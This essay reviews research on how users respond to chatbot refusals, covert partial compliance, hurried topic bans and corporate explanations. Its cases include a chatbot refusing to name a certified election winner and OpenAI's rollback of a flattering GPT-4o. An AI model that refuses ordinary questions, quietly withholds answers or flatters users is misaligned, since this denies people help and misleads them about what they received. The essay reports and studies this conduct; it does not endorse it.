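In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 Americans send requests that a cautious chatbot might refuse. Each person sent two requests to each of four chatbots. The researchers gave them an innocent motive for one and a harmful motive for the other. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for material to offend people. One request in each pair got a full answer, and the other got one of four more restrictive replies. Participants rated all 3,840 replies on scales from 1 to 7.

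| Reply | What the user gets | Satisfaction | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | A complete answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.96 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | General remarks, with no mention that anything is missing | 4.11 | 4.41 | 5.34 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | A refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.51 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | A refusal with an offer of related information | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.25 | 3.24 |
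| Direct refusal | A refusal only | 2.07 | 2.72 | 3.60 | 2.51 |

Refusing without giving a reason lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer. Adding a reason recovered only 0.77 of those points but raised the transparency rating by 1.53.

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by only 1.41 points, well under half the drop from a flat refusal. Participants also rated it the most transparent of the four restrictive replies, although it was the only one that hid that it was withholding something. They saw one reply to each request and could not press for details. Someone who asked a real chatbot who won an election, and got general remarks about how states count votes, would probably ask again. Users of DALL-E 2 exposed its hidden words within a day, and if chatbot users likewise worked out that the vagueness was deliberate, they might be angrier than if the chatbot had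 openly refused.

The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the motive accounted for 0.04%. But the effect of a refusal on satisfaction did depend on the motive, which matters for emergency patches. Adding up all the terms in Zheng and colleagues' statistical model shows that a flat refusal lowers satisfaction by about 3.9 points for people with an innocent motive and by about 3.0 for people with a harmful one. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals, but they base this on one part of the model, which excludes a separate penalty of 0.80 points for replies that didn't suit the motive, such as a refusal of an innocent request.

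Most people who run into a hurried topic ban have innocent motives, so many of its angriest critics are likely to be among them. The comparison is not exact, because participants were playing a role and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to it.

A developer may have trouble retraining a model to give the milder kind of reply, partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models seldom used it. They also found that reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial compliance last. Training with such scores would push a model towards the replies that people liked least.

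### Refusals over a series of questions

Regular users judge a chatbot on many replies, so Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, varied how often a system refused. Their 599 American participants each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with prewritten replies. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were half true and half false. Some groups saw refusals without a reason, while others were told that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

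When there were only two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale, which is still low. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

The study has no separate result for trust because the researchers averaged participants' ratings of the system as a whole on 13 items, including "trustworthy", "believable" and "reliable", into one score. Neither the number of refusals nor the explanations had a detectable effect on that score, so people can evidently dislike a refusal without rating the whole system lower. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did.

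Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated a system's answers as equally accurate whether it never refused, refused twice or refused four times. They found no sign that people believe a chatbot's answers more because its refusals make it seem careful.

These results probably understate the reaction to a topic ban. The experiment spread refusals randomly across unrelated subjects, and even the most affected participants got answers to 14 of their 18 questions. A person who asks a patched chatbot five questions about an election may get five refusals. Giving a reason helped little even when only four of 18 questions were refused. The reasons in the experiment also concerned missing or conflicting evidence, which an operator could not honestly cite when its chatbot refuses to name the winner of a certified election, as America.gov's did. Nahar and colleagues excluded political questions,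 so participants had no reason to suspect that a refusal was meant to protect someone.

### Procedural justice and explained removals

Procedural justice is the theory that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the process seems fair. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) includes consistency, transparency and voice among the elements of a fair process. Voice is the extent to which the people affected can have their views considered. If the theory holds for chatbots, a developer could make people who dislike a patch more willing to accept it by explaining it and listening to their objections.

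Some evidence from social media suggests that explaining a decision may make it seem fairer. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) describes a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Only 18% thought the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. But moderators may explain removals more often in clear-cut cases or in well-run forums, so the explanations may not have caused the difference.

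Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning explanations. They showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing profanity or hate speech, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. Some notices mentioned only a breach of the rules, others linked to the rules, and others named the specific offence. Each notice attributed the decision to a human employee or an algorithm. The participants were bystanders, like most people when a company patches a chatbot after someone else's bad exchange.

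Naming the offence made the process seem more transparent. On a seven-point scale, the transparency rating rose from 4.90 to 5.26 when the moderator was an algorithm and from 4.66 to 5.33 when it was a human. Naming the offence had no detectable effect on how fair the process or the outcome seemed. When the moderator was an algorithm, linking to the rules made the outcome seem less fair than giving no explanation, by 0.28 points, and lowered trust by 0.26. A company that answers complaints about a patch by pointing to its usage policy may therefore seem less fair and less trustworthy.

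The content the moderator removed mattered much more. Americans rated removing hate speech 1.24 points fairer than removing profanity. Other things being equal, people who completely agreed with a post rated its removal about 0.8 points less fair than people who completely disagreed.

Explanations may even provoke some people. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. After routine violations, users who got longer explanations tended to break fewer rules later, but after serious violations, longer explanations were sometimes associated with more rule-breaking. Moderators chose their own wording, so other differences between the cases may explain these patterns. The study also tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of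 tests. It did not measure whether users thought the removals were fair.

Other elements of a fair process have similar limits. Pan and colleagues found that agreement with a decision mattered far more than who had made it. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. Agreement with the outcome was again the most consistent influence, and the chance to contest a decision had little effect by itself. Users saw decisions by an algorithm as most legitimate when they agreed with them and could contest them. But when users disagreed with such a decision, the chance to contest it was associated with a significant drop in perceived legitimacy. A developer that invites appeals against a patch may therefore please mainly people who already like it.

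Republicans and Democrats may disagree about what makes a process fair. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans in which Republicans saw expert moderators as less legitimate than Democrats did. A company that defends a political patch by saying that experts approved it could therefore reassure Democrats much more than Republicans.

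People also seem to care whether a response is proportionate. Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, asked 200 Americans to rate the fairness of penalties for offensive posts on a five-point scale. For posts that were racist or sexist but legal, warnings averaged about 4.2 and permanent bans about 3.7. For posts involving terrorism, warnings averaged about 4.2 and bans about 4.6. By analogy, people may object when a company bars a chatbot from a whole topic after one bad answer, even if they accept that the answer needed fixing. Every penalty notice named the policy that the post had broken, so the study doesn't test the effect of giving an explanation.

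### Whether admitting a cause restores trust

Much of the research on repairing trust after a machine fails involves robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews experiments in which detailed explanations worked better than generic acknowledgements of a failure, and reports that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective repairs. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies that accepted fault worked better than denials. In some conditions, a denial was worse than no response.

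*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation task in which explanations repaired trust best when they attributed the robot's failure to external factors, and least well when they attributed it to a problem of integrity. It also cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations.

These findings are easier to reconcile if people distinguish between incompetence and bad faith. Someone can still seem well-meaning after admitting a mistake, but admitting dishonesty confirms any suspicion of bad faith. This would make political bias especially awkward for a company to admit, because people can interpret it as either an engineering fault or a deliberate policy.

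*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared apologies for three chatbot mistakes: a wrong booking time, an invented citation and a sexist career suggestion. In the career example, a user called Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. Alice asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. The 162 participants chose between pairs of apologies, each followed by the same corrected answer. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm.

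Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall. For the sexist suggestion, however, they preferred the empathic apology, and they did not reliably prefer the explanatory one to a bare "I'm sorry". In the explanatory apology, the chatbot attributed the bias to stereotypes in its training data, which some participants took as an excuse. Others objected to the empathic apology, calling it "emotionally woke". Of all participants, 40% described the suggestion as a minor error and 19% as a major one.

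People are likely to disagree in the same way about an apology for a politically biased answer. Those who were offended may find it inadequate, while those who saw nothing wrong may think the company has given in to the other side. The experiment can't show whether any apology restores trust, because participants only chose the one they preferred for a fictional user. They did report less trust in the chatbot's next answer after the sexist suggestion than after the wrong booking time. The chatbot apologised in the experiment, whereas after a public failure people usually hear from the company.

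Critics can also use a company's explanation as evidence against it. Google presented its tuning of Gemini as an engineering failure, but conservatives who suspected a political aim could read that account as an admission. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a partisan warning made a chatbot less persuasive, while a general notice about bias had no detectable effect. An announcement that names a political cause might work more like the partisan warning, at least for the side the bias had disadvantaged.

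Leaving out the cause is also risky, because users may discover it anyway. If a company denied the cause and the denial later proved false, users would have reason to question its honesty as well as its engineering. A company that knows an instruction was slanted therefore has a practical reason to admit it early, even if doing so lowers trust somewhat at the time.

The work cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* suggests that a robot's apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at repairing trust as its failures accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler repair would have. If people respond to companies as they do to robots, xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts would have been less effective because it revealed gaps in the prompts that the company had promised to publish.

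### OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's rollback of the flattering version of GPT-4o was easier to explain, because the fault did not favour either political party. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's first statement to late on 29 April 2025, the day after the rollback began. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the post "relatively thin".

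On 2 May, OpenAI published a much more detailed account. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its checks before release did not test for flattery. The results of its other tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

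Willison was "delighted" with the second account and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage. His reaction fits the finding that specific explanations work better than generic ones, but he is one expert. OpenAI published no figures on whether either account affected users' trust.

The same candour would have been riskier if the fault had been political. OpenAI admitted that it had put favourable user ratings ahead of its testers' doubts. If those doubts had been about a left-wing slant, conservatives could have cited the admission as proof that the company knew about the bias and accepted it. Nobody had a comparable reason to think that OpenAI wanted its chatbot to flatter people.

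OpenAI also acknowledged communication errors. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it had included too little detail in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle changes and to explain their known limitations. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it keeps that promise, given the gaps in disclosure that Abraham and Bucknall found.

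### Explanations across party lines

None of these experiments tested whether an explanation works equally well for Democrats and Republicans when the subject is political. Zheng and colleagues did not report their participants' politics. Gonçalves and colleagues used a hateful post that attacked immigrants and measured participants' attitudes to immigrants. They used those attitudes only to adjust the results, not to test whether an explanation worked differently for people who were hostile to immigrants.

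Republicans in the survey by Appel and colleagues were much more likely than Democrats to regard content removal as censorship. An explanation that a chatbot refused in order to prevent misinformation may therefore satisfy many Democrats but confirm many Republicans' objections. People may also accept a weaker reason for a fix when it helps their own side.

An average effect could hide opposite reactions in the two parties. Suppose an explanation raises trust by 0.30 standard deviations among members of one party and lowers it by 0.20 among members of the other. If the sample has equal numbers from each, the average effect is a gain of 0.05, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that the explanation hardly mattered.

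A study needs roughly 12,600 people to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between the effects in two parties, about four times as many as it needs to detect an average effect of that size. This is because each party's effect is estimated from only half the sample, and the difference between the two estimates includes the uncertainty in both.

The researchers would also need political questions on which a refusal could help either side. They could randomly give participants no reason for the refusal, a reason based on the risk of error, or an admission that earlier answers had been biased. They could also vary which party's claims the missing answer would have contradicted. Measuring trust and perceived slant separately would show whether an explanation can make a refusal seem less partisan without increasing trust in the chatbot.
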